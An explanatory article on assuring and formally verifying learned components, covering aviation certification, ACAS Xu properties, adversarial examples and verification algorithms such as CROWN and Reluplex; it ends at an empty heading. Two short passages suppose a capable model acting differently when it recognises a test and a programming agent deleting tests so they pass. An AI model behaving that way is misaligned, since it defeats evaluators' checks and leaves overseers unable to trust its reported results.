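# Assuring and verifying learned components as their capabilities grow

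## Why more capable learned components are harder to assure

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Cars use learned components to recognise objects on the road, hospitals use them to read scans, and aircraft makers have begun to build them into cockpits. Assurance is the work of giving people who depend on such a system good grounds for trusting it. For conventional software, engineers trace each written requirement to the code that implements it, but a trained network has no such code. Assurance becomes harder as components become larger or more general, or become better at their task than the people who evaluate them, although greater capability also helps in some ways.

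A modest example is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the American avionics maker Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional algorithm can do the calculation but needs a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the function as a deliberate low-risk trial, since the pilot decides whether to follow the network's recommendation. Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operational domain (the range of conditions it must work in), an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how that evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

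Such a network does only arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a very widely used design, the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, which consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative: v = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The paper's smallest example has one input, x, and two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is the first minus the second, which always equals the input. An input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and an input of −2 gives 0 − 2 = −2. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. For aircraft, engineers then freeze the weights and biases, so the network learns nothing further in service.

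### Conventional assurance, and what training does to it

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes the usual process for civil aircraft. Engineers begin with requirements and a hazard analysis. They refine each requirement into a specification exact enough to check, of the form "if condition ψ holds when the program starts, the program finishes with condition φ true." Programmers follow strict coding rules, such as a ban on recursion to keep memory use within known bounds. At every step, someone must show which requirement each piece of the design serves, so a reviewer can point to a line of code and ask why it is there.

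Engineers also derive the tests from the requirements, and structural coverage measures how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. The most critical aviation software must achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", or MC/DC, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an alarm must sound when an aircraft is low, descending and has its landing gear up. Testing every combination of these three conditions takes eight tests, but MC/DC takes four, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition with only that condition false. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that engineers use the measure to check whether their tests were thorough and to help show that the program contains no unintended functions.

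Training a component undermines this process, starting with the requirement. For many tasks, nobody can write the requirement down. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, beyond many gigabytes of pictures. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data itself as the specification, and an incomplete one, because no team can collect every possible input. The cruise-level network largely avoids this problem because the older algorithm shows what the answer should be. But a reviewer who opens the network still finds a list of numbers, none of which corresponds to any one requirement. Full test coverage also no longer distinguishes a careful set of tests from a careless one, because every input exercises all the nodes to some degree and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can score 100%.

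European regulators have responded with "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, down from requirements to implementation and back up through verification. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The FAA has doubts about a draft international standard built on this idea, because the draft focuses more on how a team developed a network than on how to evaluate the network that flies. The agency would prefer measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The two kinds of evidence can support each other, but a good development record does not compensate for a network that behaves badly.

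### Assurance, verification and testing

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as justified confidence that people can rely on a product or service. Verification is the narrower task of showing that a component meets a stated requirement. Formal verification proves this mathematically for every input in a stated set. Testing means running the component on chosen inputs and judging the outputs.

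For the cruise-level network, a test might compare its advice with the older algorithm's on ten thousand flights. A formal verification might prove that it never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, for any permitted weight and temperature. Neither would show whether pilots can rely on the function, because that also depends on the sensors that feed it and on whether the requirement was correct.

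An accurate component can still be dangerous. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a hypothetical drone that has learned by trial and reward to avoid collisions. Banking left may be a very effective way to avoid another aircraft and may earn a high reward in training. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the other aircraft's human pilot obeys the rule and the drone banks left, they may collide, even though the component did what its training rewarded.

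### Adversarial examples

In the 2010s researchers discovered that a network can do very well on average and still fail on inputs that are easy to construct. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. Given an image x and a classifier f, they sought the smallest r such that f(x + r) = l, where l is the wrong label and every pixel stays within its permitted range. They succeeded for every network and every image they studied, with changes that a person could hardly see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered image as "ostrich".

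Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible to people, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks trained on entirely different data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed it mainly to these networks being nearly linear. A tiny change to each pixel 

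slightly changes a weighted sum, and these effects add up over thousands of pixels.

Adversarial examples remain an open problem after more than a decade. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but none under attack, when the attacker may change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. Training against attacks helps but lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of 98 classifiers on the same image collection scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on ordinary images, where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. The 75.28% is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it.

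The finding matters even without an attacker, because tests drawn from ordinary use sample common inputs and can miss small clusters of nearby inputs on which the component fails.

### What growing capability adds

Larger networks take more computation to analyse. If each ReLU is fixed as either "on" or "off", the analysis reduces to linear arithmetic, but a network with n ReLUs allows up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues studied prototype collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which is small by modern standards but allows up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good algorithms skip most of these, and the team proved several properties of the networks. They also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly as networks grow. The National Academies found that formal methods do not scale to large deep networks and that engineers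 have to rely on testing instead.

A more general component also receives inputs that nobody listed. A cruise-level network handles one task within a stated domain. A car's camera will eventually record a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its makers collected the training data, and a language model accepts any text at all. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the detector is usually a learned component too, and it may lack the features needed to recognize a new input as unfamiliar. Training can also produce a hidden shortcut, as in a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. The National Academies acknowledge that, before deployment, no one can check the assumption that future surprises will resemble the known ones.

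Testing also requires a way to decide whether an answer is right, which engineers call a test oracle. The older algorithm can serve as the oracle for cruise levels, and a person can for photographs of birds. But a person's opinion may be less reliable than the output being judged when a Go program plays better than any human, or when a model writes a long technical argument in a field where it outperforms its examiners. Some answers that are hard to find are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, but many are not. An evaluator who cannot spot the errors will underestimate the error rate.

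Testing also relies on a component behaving the same way in the test as it will in use. A sufficiently capable model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which would make its test results weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Finally, people tend to give more capable components more authority, which makes each mistake more serious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by their authority. At level 1, AI assists people; at level 2, it takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight; and at level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. A poor cruise-level recommendation that a pilot notices might waste some fuel, but an equally rare error in a system that flies the aircraft could kill people, so a failure rate that is acceptable for the first system may be intolerable for the second. Bezzecchi and colleagues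 report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at the two most critical assurance levels, and that the planned first release of the international standard does not cover those levels either. However, in June 2026 EASA proposed guidance that extends to level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. Its regulations are further behind. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency's first proposed AI regulations cover systems that assist people or work with them, and in September 2026 it had yet to respond to the public comments.

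### The case that capability helps

A serious counterargument is that stronger components are safer and will become easier to assure. In most uses nobody is looking for a weak point, so day-to-day safety depends on the rate of ordinary mistakes, and stronger components make fewer of them. Error falls as training data grows, often predictably enough that designers can estimate how much data they need to reach a target accuracy. Broad training also covers more of the unusual cases that narrow training misses. If the old system errs ten times as often as the new one, a regulator who rejects the new one because it lacks a proof keeps the more dangerous system in service.

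Capable AI can also do assurance work. It can write proofs that a small program checks step by step, so engineers need not trust the system that wrote them. It can search code and other models for faults on a scale no test team could afford. This could save a lot of money, since 74% of respondents in a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive.

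Some engineers see no need for a new kind of assurance. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford of Collins Aerospace says that his company verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, however it is implemented. On this view, a pilot cares only that the function works and gives an alert when it fails. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, instead recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

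Ford's position fits the cruise-level function better than it fits a perception system, because people know what correct behaviour is for the cruise-level function and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The argument from fewer errors is sound for averages, but the network with 94.78% accuracy had no resistance to attack, which shows how little an average can reveal about the worst case. A proof needs a precise statement to prove, whether a person or an AI writes it, and Goodloe considers the shortage of such statements the biggest obstacle to formal methods here. A fault that an AI finds is valuable evidence because anyone can run the input and see the failure, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Capability therefore helps most where people can already say exactly what they want, which they cannot do for much of what they want from capable components.

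### The order of the work

Assurance starts with a requirement precise enough to check. Engineers try to prove that the component meets it for every input in a stated range. Where they cannot, they test the component, estimate how often it fails and search for the worst cases. If evaluators cannot judge the component's answers, they need other ways to check them, and each time the model changes, engineers have to reconsider whether the old evidence still applies. In operation, a simpler trusted part can monitor the component and take over when necessary. Engineers then set out the argument and its evidence in an assurance case for the person who decides whether the system is acceptable for its stated use.

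## Writing a requirement that can be checked

A requirement for a learned component usually starts as an informal goal, such as "avoid other aircraft" or "stop for pedestrians". To turn it into a specification, engineers choose a set of inputs, X, and a condition on the output, P. The specification has the form "for every x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P", where f is the function that the network computes. Programs called verifiers try to prove such statements. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that they usually search for a counterexample, which is an x in X for which f(x) does not satisfy P. One counterexample is enough to refute the specification.

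The input set X comes from the operational domain. Engineers describe the domain as ranges of physical conditions, such as speed, distance or weather, and translate these into the numbers that the network receives. That translation rests on assumptions, such as the accuracy of the sensors. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can satisfy its specification while responding to a situation that does not exist.

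### ACAS Xu

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the field's oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises its own aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. The designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table was too large for the avionics of the time, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulation.

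The collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each that Katz and colleagues studied are a prototype of this system. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they need less than 3 megabytes, where the table needed over 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
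- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

The team wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers it becomes:

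If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

A ψ of π, about 3.14, means that the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The property applies to 42 of the networks, and all 42 satisfied it. It excludes three networks that handle cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a minute or more.

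Somebody had to choose each of those numbers, and together they describe a very small region. The networks' full operating range includes distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that range. It also applies only when the aircraft are less than a second apart, closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. If the aircraft are at the same height and the intruder holds its course, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, the threshold for a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. Property 3 is a reasonable check that the advice is consistent in one region, but very weak evidence that the system prevents collisions.

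When a network violates a specification, either the network or the specification may be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the team later accepted their behaviour because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when that advisory was a turn. Property 8 also failed. Its counterexample showed that the network's output differed from the original table, so the team planned to retrain the network.

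### Robustness, monotonicity and control loops

Local robustness requires the network to give every input near a chosen input, x₀, the same class as x₀. "Near" usually means that no single input value changes by more than a small amount δ, written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ. Katz and colleagues tested this property at five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the network gave the same advice for every input within δ = 0.025, but not for every input within δ = 0.05. They concluded that engineers would have to set an acceptable threshold separately for each point.

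A monotonicity specification requires that the output does not fall when an input rises, so f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network that estimates how many records a database query will match. Its estimate must not fall as the input rises, which can be checked without knowing the correct count. The specification compares two runs of the same network. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for these specifications, could not express this directly, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) supports several networks and several runs of one network.

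Each action a controller takes changes its next input, so a specification for the whole loop also needs a model of the machine under control. One benchmark in the same competition, on the stability of a small drone, uses a function V that is zero at the target state and positive at every other state. If V falls at every step from every state in a region around the target, a drone that starts in that region will settle at the target. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate it, so a proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation holds.

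For ACAS Xu, the loop specification is much closer to the original wish. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, required that two aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet apart never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally once they have lost vertical separation. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found collisions with the original networks, usually within a minute of computing. In one case the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its path, but the system turned the ownship back into that path.

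Bak and Tran then narrowed the operational domain to ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and proved safety there for a version of the system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below that range. An operator who relied on the proof would need to keep the aircraft within the stated speeds and install the rounding step.

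### Images and language

A requirement on distance or speed can be written as a numerical limit, but no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian. The set of inputs the requirement covers is just as hard to define. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, note that specifying the inputs of a network that steers an aircraft along a runway would mean defining every possible image that looks like a runway. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives this difficulty as a reason research has concentrated on local robustness, which needs only an example image and its label.

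The MetaRoom benchmark, from the 2026 competition, applies local robustness to an indoor robot's camera. Its designers take a detailed three-dimensional scan of a scene and compute how each pixel changes as the camera moves slightly. X is every image whose pixels stay within the resulting limits, and P is that the network keeps the label it gave at the starting position, one of 20. The camera movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second leaves that range in a hundred-thousandth of a second. The specification does not cover larger movements, changes in lighting, objects that the designers did not scan, or people walking past. It is also too strict in one way, because it lets each pixel vary independently and so includes images that no camera movement could produce.

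Katz, Corso and colleagues used a different workaround for the runway. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce camera images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent other variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. They joined the generator to the steering network to form one network with four inputs, for which they could write a specification in metres and degrees. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions, and that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds if it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees.

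That guarantee covers only the images that the generator can make. The team trained it on 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and left other weather and times of day to future work. They checked the generator by measuring how closely it could reproduce each training picture. This is a useful test of whether it has learned the training set, but it doesn't detect conditions missing from that set, such as rain.

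A sentence has no pixels to adjust, so language needs another substitute. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. The safeNLP benchmark, also in the competition, is based on that duty. Its designers took sentences in which a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and varied each one by changing characters, replacing words and having a language model rephrase it. A separate model converted every version into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers meant to represent its meaning. For each sentence, the designers found the smallest box containing its embedding and those of its variants. The specification requires a small network to classify every point in that box as the same kind of question.

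*NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such shapes and what sentences mean. A user may phrase the question so that it falls outside every box, and a box may contain points that match no sentence or match one with a different meaning. The specification also assumes that the embedding model works, and it covers only recognising the question, so a chatbot could recognise it every time and still claim to be human.

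### How specifications go wrong

A specification with a general name can still be too narrow, as "robustness" is in MetaRoom. It can also describe a different component from the one in use. Some databases find records with a tree of small networks, in which the first network chooses which one runs next. Verification tools handled that choice poorly, so one competition benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the tree.

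A useless component can satisfy some specifications. A network that labels every image "chair" has perfect local robustness, and a collision-avoidance network that always advises "strong right" satisfies property 3 of ACAS Xu. Engineers can exclude such networks by adding a requirement that they would fail. Property 6, for example, requires "clear of conflict" for certain intruders that are at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead, so the network that always advises "strong right" fails it. Accuracy tests similarly exclude useless image classifiers, though without a proof.

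The most serious gap in a requirement is omitting the harm that matters. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near collisions with and without it. As Bak and Tran observe, a system can do well on that measure and still cause new collisions. Suppose it prevents a hundred collisions and causes two. The comparison shows a large improvement, and a requirement based on it would allow the two new collisions. Regulators may decide to accept that trade, but they can only do so if someone has counted the collisions caused separately from those prevented.

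These gaps become much wider when developers describe a task only in prose. For example, developers might tell an assistant to "answer patients' questions about their medicines accurately and never give harmful advice". X is then any text in any language, together with everything said earlier in the conversation. P depends on facts that may not appear in the text, such as what else the patient is taking. Engineers could write a checkable rule for part of the task, such as never recommending more than the maximum dose of a listed drug. But an assistant that refuses every question would satisfy that rule, and so would one that recommends a dose within the limit of a drug that is dangerous for that patient.

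Requirements are harder to write for systems that act over many steps, because these systems form a control loop with their environment. Bak and Tran could write down equations for two aircraft, but nobody has equations for a company's computer systems and the people who use them. Greater capability can also make a loose requirement more dangerous. If a programming agent's task is to make every test pass, a weak agent may fail, while a stronger one may find that it can delete the tests. Developers can ask another model to judge whether the agent did what they meant, which is far more flexible than using a formula. But P then depends on the judgement of a second learned component, which has no precise specification either.

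## Proving a requirement for a neural network

A small network is enough to show how the main methods of verification work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes and one output:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement y ≤ 2.5 is true because the largest possible output is 2. The network reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, for example, where both hidden nodes equal 1. Trying inputs one at a time cannot prove the requirement, because a proof needs an upper limit on y that holds for every input in the square.

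### Interval bounds

Interval propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each node's value, layer by layer. Here, z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Since the upper bound of 4 is more than 2.5, the calculation does not prove the requirement.

The limit is too high because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. Intervals record the range of each node but not which inputs produce which values, so the sum combines two values that never occur together. The error can grow quickly with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports that replacing tighter bounds with intervals for some inner nodes shifted the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

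One remedy, called input splitting, is to cut the input square into slices. If x₂ varies only from 0 to 0.5, then z₁ is at most 1.5 and z₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 2.5. The other three slices of the same width give the same limit, and the four together prove the requirement. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, but cutting each of ten inputs into four makes over a million boxes, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

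### Linear bounds

A better method carries formulas through the network instead of ranges. ReLU is not linear, but over a known range a straight line can lie entirely above it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the line through the function's two end points. Using it for both hidden nodes gives:

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel. This could not happen with intervals, which had already discarded x₂. The remaining error comes from the lines. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, each line equals 1.5, while each ReLU equals 1.

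The same idea works for any node whose input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and equals 0. Only when l is negative and u is positive does the ReLU need approximating, and researchers call such a node unstable. Its two lines are:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into an algorithm for deep networks, called CROWN. It works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it does the following:

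1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the nodes in the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each unstable node with its upper line if the node's weight is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
3. It replaces each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer's nodes, collects the terms and repeats the process until only the inputs remain.
4. It finds the maximum of the resulting linear formula over the input range. This is the formula's value at the centre of the range, plus the size of each coefficient times the distance that input can move from the centre.

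For the small network, the formula is x₁ + 2. It equals 2 at the centre, and x₁ can move by at most 1, so its maximum is 3. Choosing the lines for a hidden node requires its l and u, so CROWN first runs the same backward pass for each hidden node as if that node were the output. Zhang and colleagues computed a guarantee for a network of more than 10,000 nodes in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, using different pairs of lines.

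The slope α has not mattered so far because both hidden nodes have positive weights, so the upper limit on y used only the upper lines. The lower limit does depend on α. If both nodes use the same slope, y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁, which can be as low as −2α. A slope of 1 gives a limit of −2, and a slope of 0 gives a limit of 0, which is the true minimum. The best slopes are not obvious in a deep network, so *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusted them step by step with the kind of gradient method used to train networks. The result became known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the adjustment can stop at any point without making the proof wrong.

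### Splitting on the ReLUs

The linear bound of 3 is still above 2.5, so the next step is to split the problem into two cases by the sign of x₁ + x₂.

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 2. This half is proved.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. Only h₂ still needs its line, so y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can be as high as 3. This half is still open.

Splitting the open half on the sign of x₁ − x₂ finishes the proof:

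- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

Splitting recovers the link between the two nodes because, within each part, each ReLU becomes an exact linear formula that still contains x₂. Where both ReLUs are on, the +x₂ and −x₂ terms cancel exactly. The same split would not have helped the interval method, which would still put both nodes between 0 and 2 in that part and give y ≤ 4.

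In the general procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound for each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the others again. The order of the splits can greatly affect the number of parts, so verifiers estimate which ReLU split would tighten the bound most. Some try several candidate splits before choosing one.

Bound propagation has a weakness here, which is that it does not use the condition that defines a part. Consider a lower limit on y in the half where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. There h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ is never negative, so y ≥ x₁ + x₂. The backward pass minimises this over the whole square and gets −2, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, a point outside the half in question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, corrected this with an extra term. Since x₁ + x₂ is not negative in this half, subtracting any non-negative multiple of it keeps the limit true:

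y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0, the correct minimum. In optimisation, β is called a dual variable, and each split has its own. The verifier adjusts these variables with the same gradient method it uses for the slopes.

The extra term also handles combinations of splits that no input can satisfy. In Katz and colleagues' network, whose output always equals its input x, the hidden nodes are max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If a verifier treats both as on, the output becomes x − (−x) = 2x, which reaches 2 when x = 1. But only x = 0 satisfies both conditions. In a larger network, such a case could leave the verifier with a bound that is too high and no ReLU left to split. Xu and colleagues used a linear programming solver to detect these cases, whereas β-CROWN detects them through the dual variables.

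Computing bounds quickly turned out to matter more than keeping the number of splits low. On 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, a branch-and-bound verifier that solved a linear program for each part averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 parts per property. It ran out of time on 36 properties, with a limit of one hour each. Wang and colleagues' verifier examined about 208,000 parts per property, but it averaged 118 seconds and ran out of time on only three. It took well under a thousandth of a second per part, compared with more than two seconds for the older verifier, because a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many parts at once.

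### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never reports a false requirement as proved. Interval propagation and linear bounds are both sound because the output never exceeds their limits of 4 and 3, although both limits are higher than necessary. A program that tested only the four points where each input is 0.5 or −0.5 would find no output above 1. If it then reported y ≤ 1.5 as proved, it would be unsound.

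A complete verifier always reaches a yes or no answer if it has enough time. Linear bounds alone are incomplete, because they give only "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it also detects impossible combinations of ReLU states, because every formula is exact after enough splits. Given the false requirement y ≤ 1.5, it would reach the part where both ReLUs are on and y = 2x₁, and return a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

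Verifiers usually also search for counterexamples, using the methods that produce adversarial examples. The output for any input they try is a lower bound on the maximum. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2 and the linear bound gives 3, so the maximum of y is between 2 and 3. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens both bounds until the gap between them is small enough. Its result therefore includes a measure of how far the network is from breaking the requirement, as well as whether the network meets it.

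With limited time, even a complete verifier leaves some cases undecided. On one small classifier of handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved local robustness for 16.0% of 1,000 images, and Wang and colleagues' verifier proved it for 69.9%. For another 15.8%, either the network misclassified the image or an attack succeeded. The remaining 14.3% had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Solvers

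Other verifiers write the network as a set of constraints and look for a counterexample that satisfies all of them. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities. It treats z and h as separate variables, temporarily allows values that violate the constraints between them, and repairs one violated constraint at a time.

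In outline, the algorithm could check whether y can reach 1.5 as follows. Every variable starts at 0. Since y is too low, the algorithm raises it to 1.5, and raises h₁ to 1.5 to keep y = h₁ + h₂. Now h₁ no longer equals ReLU(z₁), so z₁ also rises to 1.5. That requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 satisfy. These inputs make z₂ equal to 0.5, so h₂ rises to 0.5 and y rises to 2. Every constraint now holds, so y can reach 1.5, and the algorithm has shown this without splitting any ReLU.

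For y > 2.5, the repairs can never succeed. Katz and colleagues' program splits a ReLU into its two cases after five attempts to repair it, and reports the requirement as proved once it has found every case impossible. Its successor, Marabou, adds a search that minimises the total amount by which the ReLU constraints are broken.

Mixed-integer programming uses general-purpose optimisation software instead. Each unstable ReLU receives a switch, b, which must be 0 or 1. For a node of the small network, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, would write:

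z = h − s, 0 ≤ h ≤ 2(1 − b), 0 ≤ s ≤ 2b

When b = 0, s must be 0 and h = z, so the ReLU is on. When b = 1, h must be 0 and the ReLU is off. The software often begins by letting b take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. Then h ≤ 2 − 2b and h ≤ z + 2b, and averaging the two gives h ≤ 0.5z + 1. CROWN uses the same line, so the two approaches start from the same approximation but improve on it differently. Li and colleagues found that the running time of mixed-integer programming grew exponentially with the number of switches.

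NeuralSAT borrows a technique called clause learning from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of on and off states is impossible, it records the combination and never explores it again. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for impossible combinations in advance by switching each unstable ReLU on and off in turn and computing quick bounds. In the small network, switching h₁ off leaves y = h₂ ≤ 2, so any input with y > 2.5 must have h₁ on, and by the same reasoning it must have h₂ on. But when both are on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, so no input gives y > 2.5 and the proof is complete without branching. Adding the technique to two leading verifiers let them prove up to 34% more requirements.

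### Reachable sets

Another family of methods tracks the shape of the whole input set through the network. In the small network, the square of inputs becomes a diamond of possible values for (z₁, z₂), with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). ReLU then moves every point with a negative coordinate onto an axis. This leaves a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where h₁ + h₂ is at most 2. Interval propagation replaces the diamond with the square that surrounds it, and that square's corner at (2, 2) produces the limit of 4.

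An exact calculation has to cut the shape wherever a ReLU changes state, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Tools therefore often enclose the shape in a simpler one, such as a zonotope, a symmetric shape (like the diamond) made by adding line segments together. The tool nnenum switches between coarse and precise shapes as needed. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can also compute the exact set of all inputs that break a requirement, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That set is more useful than a single counterexample to an engineer who has to repair the network or restrict its operational domain.

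### Why exact verification can take so long

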